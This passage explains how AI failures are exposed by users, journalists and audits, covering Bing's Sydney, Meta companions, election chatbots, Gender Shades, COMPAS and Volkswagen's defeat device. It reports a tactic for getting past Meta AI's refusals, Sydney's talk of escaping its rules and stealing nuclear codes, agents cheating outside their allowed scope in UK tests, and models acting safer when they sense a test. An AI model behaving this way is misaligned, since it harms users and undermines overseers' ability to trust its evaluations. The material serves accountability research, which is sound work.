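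The calculation assumes that failures occur at random. A skilled tester who aims at likely weak points will do better. A tester who sends only single prompts may never find a failure that appears after hours of conversation, however many prompts they send. Testers can also miss failures that aren't rare. If one conversation in a hundred contains a failure, 2,000 prompts should produce about 20 examples. GPT-4o's flattery was probably common enough for a modest test to detect, but OpenAI had no test for it before release.

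When a chatbot has many users, it is hard to estimate its failure rate from the number of posts about failures. A hundred posts a day could mean that the chatbot fails once in a million conversations and every affected user posts, or that it fails once in ten thousand and only 1% of affected users post.

Published failure rates can also be misread. Google said in May 2024 that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, and most wrong answers are neither. TechSpot reports that in a 2026 test for the New York Times, the start-up Oumi found false information in about one in ten AI Overviews.

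### What users cannot see

Some failures don't show up in any single case. Suppose hiring software rejects 500 of 1,000 equally qualified men and 600 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The extra 100 rejections are the harm, but none of the 600 women can tell whether she is one of the 100. Comparing results with friends won't help much, because among 20 men and 20 women we would expect 10 and 12 rejections, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Only someone with many results from both groups can see the pattern.

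Users also cannot see failures inside a company. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found too little reporting by developers and users, and warned that failures in internal processes were missing or underrepresented. Even professionals who see an agent misbehave at work may be unable to publish the transcript because it contains their employer's code or data.

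Complaints about ordinary products also miss faults that users can't see. Owners of Volkswagen's diesel cars drove them every day without noticing the excess emissions. When a fault is visible, the owner of a broken kettle has one advantage over a chatbot user, because the kettle stays broken and an engineer can take it apart. The chatbot user has only a record of the output, but can easily repeat the test a hundred times and send the prompt to strangers.

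Older complaint systems also bring reports together. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to it because no single report is certain, but many together can reveal a pattern. Most complaints about chatbots are scattered across X and Reddit, but Australia's online safety regulator does collect reports of image-based abuse. According to Deepfake Watch, these reports doubled after late December 2025, and the regulator opened an investigation into Grok.

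### Users and the five tests

Users are the best at bringing AI failures to light. They were the first to point out Google's strange answers and GPT-4o's flattery, and the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the agent failures that developers had posted on X. Grok is a partial exception because of a report in May 2025.

A user's post alone rarely proves that a failure happened. Reporters confirmed Google's failure by repeating the searches, and OpenAI admitted GPT-4o's. Users also cannot show how common a failure is. Journalists and researchers, rather than users, counted Grok's public images, and nobody outside the company could count the ones people made privately in the app.

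Users learn almost nothing about what a company knew, although a dated complaint can prove that the company was warned. The clearest evidence of what xAI knew came from child-safety and civil society groups. Reuters reports that they told xAI in 2025 that it was close to unleashing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

Whether a post leads to a change seems to depend on whom the failure hurts. Flattery irritated OpenAI's customers, and the company reversed it in days. Google announced its fixes to AI Overviews about a week after the first screenshots. Willison writes in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that he had heard developers use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture. Grok's images, by contrast, gave the users who requested them what they wanted and harmed someone else. On 6 January, while the images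 were spreading, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history.

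## Journalists who test AI products

Journalists can choose what to look for, repeat a test many times and ask the company to explain the result, while users report the failures they happen to run into. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a large test of this kind. Before the US midterm elections, the Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. In 48 percent of cases, the chatbot did not name the address's congressional district. When it did, it named the wrong one 22 percent of the time, so a voter at that address would have read about candidates they could not vote for.

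### How to run a test

1. Choose a claim the company has made. OpenAI and Anthropic had both advertised partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, which gave the Post a standard that the companies could hardly call unfair.
2. Write prompts that an ordinary user might type. The Post simply asked for a guide to all the races and candidates at an address. Google's autocomplete suggestions are another good source because they reflect what people search for.
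3. Decide on accounts and personas. Start with fresh accounts and change one detail at a time. If one test account belongs to a teenager in Ohio and another to an adult in Texas, nobody can tell whether age or place explains a difference.
4. Fix the number of runs and define a failure before starting. A reporter who keeps going until the chatbot produces something shocking, and then stops, will nearly always have a story.
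5. Keep full logs, including the dull answers. On 20 October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing survey data. A nonprofit had been collecting chatbots' answers about the elections since July, so it could search them for the fake polls. Two days later, Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reported 869 answers that quoted them.
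6. Have someone else score the answers, preferably without knowing which product wrote them. For the 2024 test in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information*, several experts rated each answer, and the headline figure counted those that a majority had judged inaccurate.
7. Seek the company's reply, but finish the main run first. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after the Post contacted them, so a later test would have measured a different product.
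8. Publish the method, with the prompts, dates, settings and number of clean answers.

A failure rate also depends on what the failures are divided by. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts in the Post's test, but only because they usually named no district. If a chatbot names a district for 10 of 100 addresses and gets four wrong, its error rate is 4 percent of all addresses or 40 percent of the districts it named, and readers need both figures. About 11 percent of all the Post's guides named a wrong district (0.52 × 0.22).

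### How far to push: Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its Bing search engine and opened it to a small group of testers. On the evening of 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes the conversation, and the newspaper published the whole transcript.

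Roose first asked about the chatbot's name and rules, and got cheerful, evasive answers. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress, and asked the chatbot to tap into its own and be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose pressed it about extreme wishes, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter then appeared to delete the message.

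After about an hour, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose. He answered that he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but it kept telling him that he didn't love his wife. It helped him shop for a garden rake when he asked, then went back to saying it loved him.

Roose's prompts clearly shaped the answers about freedom and viruses. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the chatbot to an improv performer, who builds on whatever a partner offers. The transcript shows that Roose told the chatbot "i feel good about you!" and praised it for being honest and vulnerable before it declared its love, though he writes that the declaration came "out of nowhere". Readers can judge how much this mattered only because the newspaper published the full transcript.

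Roose ran the test for his column after seeing other users' screenshots, as he explained in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), so the failure had already come to light before he wrote about it. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) describes an even earlier report from India. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta shared hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney in a post on Microsoft's support forum. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had begun testing a chatbot of that name in India in late 2020.

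Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but if Gupta's post was genuine, a user had already reported something similar to the company.

A reporter can reasonably push a chatbot hard if the story tells readers how hard. The simplest way is to report the message at which each failed conversation went wrong. If 3 of 100 conversations fail by the fifth message and 40 by the fiftieth, readers can see the risk to a casual user and to a persistent one.

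### Posing as a child: Meta's companions

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers an assistant called Meta AI and lets users create chatbot characters. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) began when insiders told the newspaper that Meta's staff were worried about the chatbots having sexual conversations with minors. Reporters then held hundreds of test conversations over several months, starting in January 2025.

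Some of the test accounts were registered on Instagram with an age of 13. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with them, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It did the same in the licensed voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena with a tester who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but the reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

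In tests like these, an adult has to pose as a child. An account registered to an adult cannot show how the product responds to children, and no responsible editor would ask a real child to do the testing. The reporter is lying to a machine and its maker, which is easier to defend than lying to a vulnerable person. The reporter should still stay away from real children on the platform, never request images, and decide how much of the transcript to print, as the Journal did when it left out the more explicit passages.

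Registering an account with a false age tests a different safeguard from stating an age in the chat. After the Journal shared its findings, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI. But in the last days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed it when a user said they were underage. If the Journal had retested only accounts registered to minors, it could have wrongly reported that the problem was solved.

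### Public product or developer interface: voting questions

In November 2026 the American public radio network NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, which reported on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned from the consultancy Dewey Digital. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the main results.

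The researchers took common questions about 63 close races from Google's autocomplete and put them word for word to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By 20 October they had 151,872 answers.

The 14 percent figure comes from a smaller part of the data, an October sample of answers about how to vote. In that sample, 13.9 percent of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Gardner does not give the sample's size, so readers cannot work out its margin of error. Across all the questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

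According to Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7 percent. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

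Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which lets a program send prompts to the model without the public app. This makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but the app may add instructions, searches or warnings that the developer interface lacks. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

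Claude also did badly in the Post's test, where it named the wrong district for more than one address in five. That is only weak support for the nonprofit, because the task was different. A direct comparison would be better and could be small. Typing a hundred questions into the public product would measure an error rate of 33 percent to within about nine percentage points, enough to distinguish it from 10 percent.

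In the 2024 test, expert raters found about half of the answers inaccurate. The testers had used developer interfaces, and they conceded in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that these do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Meta objected that its model Llama 2 was meant for developers. The testers replied, in the Los Angeles Times' version of the article (2024), that chatbots anyone could use, such as Poe, ran on it. Testing a developer interface is therefore fair when other companies build products on the model, but for claims about what the public sees, results from the public product should take precedence.

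The definition of a bad answer can change the result as much as the interface does. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by ISD, a research group that tracks online disinformation, reports that 29 percent of answers to generic English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Excluding answers that were only incomplete or unclear lowers the figure to 12 percent, close to the nonprofit's 14 percent.

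### Would an ordinary user see these failures?

Companies often object that reporters provoke failures that no ordinary user would see. A Meta spokesman called the Journal's scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" and spoke of people who spend hours manipulating the product.

The objection that journalists provoke the failures they report is strongest for Roose's conversation with Bing. Roose conceded that most people would not spend two hours discussing a chatbot's existence. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* put the share of chats with 50 or more messages at about 1 percent. But 1 percent of a million chats is 10,000, and some of those would probably turn strange even if the user never raised Jung's idea of a shadow self, as Roose did. In Gupta's account, comparing Sydney, the Bing chatbot, to a robot called Sofia was enough to make it rude.

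A Meta employee contradicted the company's spokesman, writing in an internal note that there were several examples of the AI breaking its rules "within a few prompts", even when the tester had said they were 13. The Journal also reported that companionship was the main use of Meta's characters, so romantic conversations were not unusual. A curious teenager might be as persistent as a reporter. Still, the true rate remains unknown, because the Journal did not publish how many of its hundreds of conversations turned sexual, and Meta is not reported to have offered any usage figures in its defence.

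The objection does not hold for the voting tests, because the nonprofit copied questions that people type into Google and the Post made a plain request that any voter might make. Anthropic's complaint about the developer interface was different because it concerned the product tested, not the tester's behaviour.

A journalist's test shows that a failure can happen, even if the company is right that the failure takes effort to produce. The effort required affects how common the failure is, and the company has the usage data that could show how often it happens.

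### What a clean result shows

Some tests find little wrong. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the network's own experiment, in which chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by foreign states. The chatbots did better than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse. This comparison is useful because people who give up on a chatbot will look for the information elsewhere.

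A clean result can rule out a high failure rate, but not a low one. Suppose a chatbot fails with probability p each time, and a tester makes n independent tries. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a journalist asks an AI product n questions and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such tests would have turned up a failure. The rate could still be about 10 percent after 30 clean answers and 1 percent after 300, which would mean 10,000 bad answers per million questions.

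The tries must also be independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 300 times reveals little about how the product handles other questions. If failures depend mainly on the wording, ten questions asked 30 times each are closer to ten tries than to 300. A long conversation counts as one try, no matter how many messages it contains.

Newspapers have more reason to publish alarming results than reassuring ones, so published tests probably make chatbots look worse than they are. Deciding before a test to publish the results either way would reduce this bias.

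### Theranos, and the limits of testing

Theranos, an American company, claimed that its device could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal began to investigate in 2015 after a tip. In his book *Bad Blood* (2018), he recounts having his blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp, an established laboratory, and finding that several results differed.

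One man's results could not show which laboratory was wrong, let alone why. Former employees explained that Theranos's own device was unreliable and that the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. No customer could have learned about the use of other machines from a test report.

Journalists who test chatbots can gather far more evidence of this kind than Carreyrou could, because they can easily repeat a prompt hundreds of times. But they depend on insiders as much as he did to learn what the company knew. The Journal's tests showed how Meta AI treated testers posing as teenagers, but its account of the company's decisions came from staff. They said that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained in 2023 that the team was being too cautious. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had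 resisted adding safeguards.

Undercover work carries legal risks. In 1992 reporters for the American network ABC used false job applications to get work at the supermarket chain Food Lion and filmed there with hidden cameras. A jury awarded the company about $5.5 million in punitive damages. An appeals court left it with $2, for trespass and disloyalty to an employer, but only after years of litigation.

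A journalist can test a chatbot without submitting a false job application, but giving a false age will usually break the product's terms of use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. The company may still close the account or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have different rules. Sexual role-play involving a child is especially risky to test, because some countries, including Canada, treat certain written material as child pornography. A newsroom should get legal advice before testing begins.

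### Journalists and the five tests

Journalists sometimes make a failure public and sometimes confirm one that others have found. Users had posted about Sydney before Roose wrote about it. The Journal seems to have been the first to publicise the behaviour of Meta's companions, though Meta's staff had already found it.

Journalists are better at establishing that a failure happened. A reporter with full logs, repeated runs and a reply from the company has much stronger evidence than a user with a screenshot. Microsoft and Meta both disputed how typical the conversations were, but neither is reported to have denied that they took place.

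A test's design affects how well it shows how often a product fails. Roose had one conversation, and the Journal published no failure rate. The Post and the nonprofit counted failures, but their percentages apply to the questions they asked, which may differ from what voters ask. ProPublica went further with COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, by checking thousands of scores against what the defendants later did.

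Journalists can learn almost nothing about what a company knew by testing its product alone. The Journal relied on sources inside Meta for that, and Reuters later obtained the company's internal rules for chatbots.

Journalists' tests often lead to quick changes, perhaps because companies want the article that reports a failure to mention the fix too. Meta changed its products before the Journal published its article. A letter to Zuckerberg, released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), cited the article three days after it appeared. Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides after the Post showed it the errors.

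The changes companies make in response may be partial or short-lived. A sexualised schoolgirl character was still available on Meta's platforms two months after the Journal sent the company transcripts of its chats. Microsoft limited Bing chats to five exchanges per session the day after Roose's column appeared. Within a week, users were asking for longer conversations and the company began to raise the limit, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*.

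## Independent audits

The Washington Post's test of voter guides was an audit because it was independent and had a stated method and sample. Roose's conversation with Bing was only a probe. A few probes can show that a failure is possible, but an audit can also show how often it happens and to whom. This information matters most when no single case looks wrong.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. These figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model would have flagged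 22 of those, along with about 159 patients without sepsis. Doctors see one alert at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these error rates on the ward.

### Gender Shades, step by step

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female. Their audit and its follow-up cover every step an auditor has to take.

Buolamwini and Gebru began by defining the harm, which was that a product sold for everyone might work worse for some people. Results for all women, or for all dark-skinned people, could hide a bigger problem among dark-skinned women, so they compared four groups, mainly by error rate: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The overall error rate of Microsoft's software was only 6.3 percent, which would have been misleading on its own.

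The next step was to build a sample with enough people in every group. A US government test set contained 500 people, but only about 22 of them were darker-skinned women. The approximate margin of error for a measured rate p in a group of n people is:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale. About 270 were darker-skinned women. If the true error rate is 20 percent, a test on that many women measures it to within five percentage points, compared with 17 points for a test on 22 women.

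Using politicians' portraits also avoided a privacy problem. IBM later built a more diverse collection from photographs on Flickr, and *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) points out that the people pictured had not agreed to this use.

The software was easy to access because IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ all offered it to outside developers. In April and May 2017, the three products misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

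Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap. They looked at only the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. In that group, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

In December 2017, the auditors sent the three companies the paper with all company names removed, about seven weeks before the results became public. This gave the companies time to reply and start on a fix.

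The last step was to repeat the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, which the companies had not received. *Actionable Auditing*, the 2019 follow-up, reports the results. The repeat test also covered Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
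| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the table can't prove that being named caused the improvement. But IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is better evidence than timing alone.

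IBM repeated the test itself and got an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors found. It had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. An auditor should state in advance how to treat uncertain answers, because a company can improve its score considerably by leaving them out.

The improvement was also narrow. In October 2019, Raji and colleagues tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, Microsoft's accuracy at labelling gender differed by only 0.25 percentage points between the best and worst groups, and Amazon's by 0.5. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19 points. But Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points when their software estimated age. The two companies seem to have fixed the gap that auditors had publicly measured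 and left a similar one in another task.

### Ways to get access

Sending photographs to a public interface is the simplest form of access, but it works only for products that outsiders can query, and it doesn't show how customers use the results. Auditors have four other options:

- Dummy accounts, like those the Wall Street Journal registered as teenagers, stand in for different kinds of user. They suit products that personalise their output, but a new account may not receive what a long-standing user would.
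- Donated data comes from volunteers who export their chats or install software that records what a product shows them. It captures real use, but volunteers are not a random sample, and their conversations may contain other people's secrets.
- Public-records laws can oblige a government agency to release the scores its software has produced. They rarely reach a private company's code.
- An institution that uses a system, such as a hospital, can supply the inputs, the outputs and what happened afterwards. This is the richest form of access, but the institution decides whether to cooperate and may set conditions on publication.

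### COMPAS and the choice of measure

COMPAS is software that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its vendor, Northpointe, treated the calculations as a trade secret. According to *Machine Bias* (2016), Northpointe told ProPublica, which published the article, which kinds of factor went into the score but not how the software combined them.

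ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores through a public-records request in Florida, which has strong open-records laws. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the Broward County sheriff supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched these people to about 80,000 criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases suggested that nearly 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

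For the main comparison, ProPublica used data on 7,214 people and counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as having reoffended. It treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, scored 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
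| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| All who scored 5 or more | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the COMPAS software had marked as risky. It was 44.8 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants.

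Northpointe rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It accused ProPublica of several statistical errors, chiefly ignoring that the two groups reoffend at different rates. It preferred to use predictive value, the share of people marked as risky who went on to reoffend. The last line of the table shows that this share was similar for both groups, and slightly higher for Black defendants.

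Both sides could cite the same data because the two measures conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the software fails to mark as risky. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different p, their FPRs must differ.

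Risk-scoring software can treat two groups equally by Northpointe's measure, the share of people marked as risky who reoffend, and unequally by ProPublica's, the share of people who do not reoffend but are marked as risky (the false-positive rate). Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 reoffend in the first group and 400 in the second. In both groups, the software catches 60 percent of reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it marks as risky reoffend. In the first group it marks 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, so the false-positive rate is 40 percent (200 of the 500 who do not reoffend). In the second group it marks 400 people, 160 of them wrongly, so the rate is 27 percent (160 of 600).

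Only perfect predictions or equal rates of reoffending would remove the conflict between the two measures of fairness. In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. A judge who reads a high score wants to know how many people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who would never reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly marked as risky. Auditors can't use the equation to decide which concern should count for more, so they have to argue openly for their choice.

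Both measures also depend on arrest data. If police were more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the data would exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and equal predictive value would no longer show that the scores were fair.

Because ProPublica published its data, the economist Barenstein was able to find a mistake in it (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whose COMPAS assessments came too late for a full two-year follow-up, while correctly dropping everyone else assessed after the same date. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from about 36 percent to 45. The error also distorted the predictive values, but not the false-positive rates, which are based only on people who did not reoffend.

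### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the software's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later medical records.

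The auditors checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Ranking patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The auditors could also explain the gap because they could see what the software predicted. It predicted patients' future health-care costs and used them as a measure of need. But US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Testing only the cost predictions could have missed the problem, since they could be accurate even when the software was wrong about need. ProPublica had no comparable access to COMPAS, so it could measure a disparity but not establish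 its cause.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. A trial version that predicted health as well as costs reduced the bias by 84 percent, though that result does not show that every hospital using the product received the change. When the study came out, the team was still working with the developer on a remedy, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

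### Audits of 2026: agents that cheat

Auditors now also test whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, break rules. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a research body in the British government, published results on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. The institute used an automated monitor to check each model's full reasoning and actions for cheating. It then tested the monitor on cases that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. The monitor does miss some, so the published rates are lower bounds.

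The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, so questioning an agent is a poor substitute for reading its logs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The institute also warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, partly because their methods could be harder to detect.

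When tests like these rank several models, small gaps between the models mean little. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios, each run equally often. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 percent, so a single scenario could explain a four-point gap between two models. A 40-point gap would require differences in at least ten scenarios. The rates also apply only to the chosen scenarios and may not match how often the models cheat in everyday work.

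At least one audit from 2026 has already had some effect, according to Microsoft. The company told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers after Innovating for the Public Good tested chatbots on voting questions. Repeating the October questions would show how much the answers had improved.

### Volkswagen and systems that recognise a test

An audit is useful only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use, and Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars. The engineers tested the cars in a laboratory and also drove them on ordinary routes with portable instruments attached.

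On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit in the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagens' high readings.

The engineers published their results in May 2014 but could not explain why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators tested the cars again and found emissions were still too high. In September 2015, with approval of its 2016 models at stake, Volkswagen admitted that its software switched the emission controls fully on only during the official test, which it recognised from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

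AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody has programmed them to. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied covert actions, such as withholding information from a user. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and experiments that altered this awareness indicated that it was part of the cause. An audit may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

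Auditors can come closest to a road test by giving the model tasks copied from real work, through ordinary accounts that don't identify the tester. They can also compare their results with conversations donated by users. If a model fails in 1 percent of test conversations and 5 percent of comparable donated ones, the test understates the failure rate. The model may detect that it is being tested, or the test questions may be easier.

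### Legal risks and protection for researchers

Many products' terms of use prohibit automated queries, false accounts or attempts to work out how the system functions, and an audit may need all three. Academics brought *Sandvig v. Barr* because they wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using invented job seekers. The court ruled that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a study of racial bias may not qualify.

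Companies can still stop an audit without a criminal prosecution. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to record the political advertisements they saw. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts from the site for research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but a small organisation still has to pay to defend itself.

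*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers who test a product in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualifies. Bug bounties already protect some testers, but usually only for the kinds of flaw the company has chosen to include. The proposal's weakness is that it is voluntary, and companies have less reason to adopt it if they have something to hide.

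The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to internal data for studying certain risks to society. The detailed procedure for requesting data took effect in October 2025. The law does not give researchers a general right to data from AI developers.

For now, an auditor should take legal advice before creating accounts, keep the number of queries modest, and avoid collecting other people's personal data. Writing down which terms of service the test will break and why no other method would work also helps, since the record may later be evidence of good faith.

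### Audits and the five tests

Audits can reveal failures that the people affected cannot see. A single defendant could not have discovered COMPAS's false-positive rates, and a single patient could not have compared scores with thousands of others. But auditors have to suspect a problem before they can design a test for it, so users are more likely to find unexpected failures, such as Google's AI-generated advice to put glue on pizza.

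A well-documented audit is strong evidence that a failure is real. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis and interpretation of its figures, but the false-positive counts have held up. Publishing the data helps even when it exposes an error in the audit, as it did with ProPublica's, because others can then check which conclusions still hold.

Audits are also the best outside channel for showing how common a failure is, provided the sample resembles real use. Gender Shades used well-lit, posed portraits, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

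Measuring a system's error rate may still reveal little about the harm it causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. An audit of the detector would have recorded one false alarm, but the harm came from a procedure that sent police before anyone had checked the image. In the 1,331 incidents involving children that it examined, the study linked harm more often to misuse, poor oversight and the setting in which people used a system than to defects in the model, though its coders agreed only moderately on these causes.

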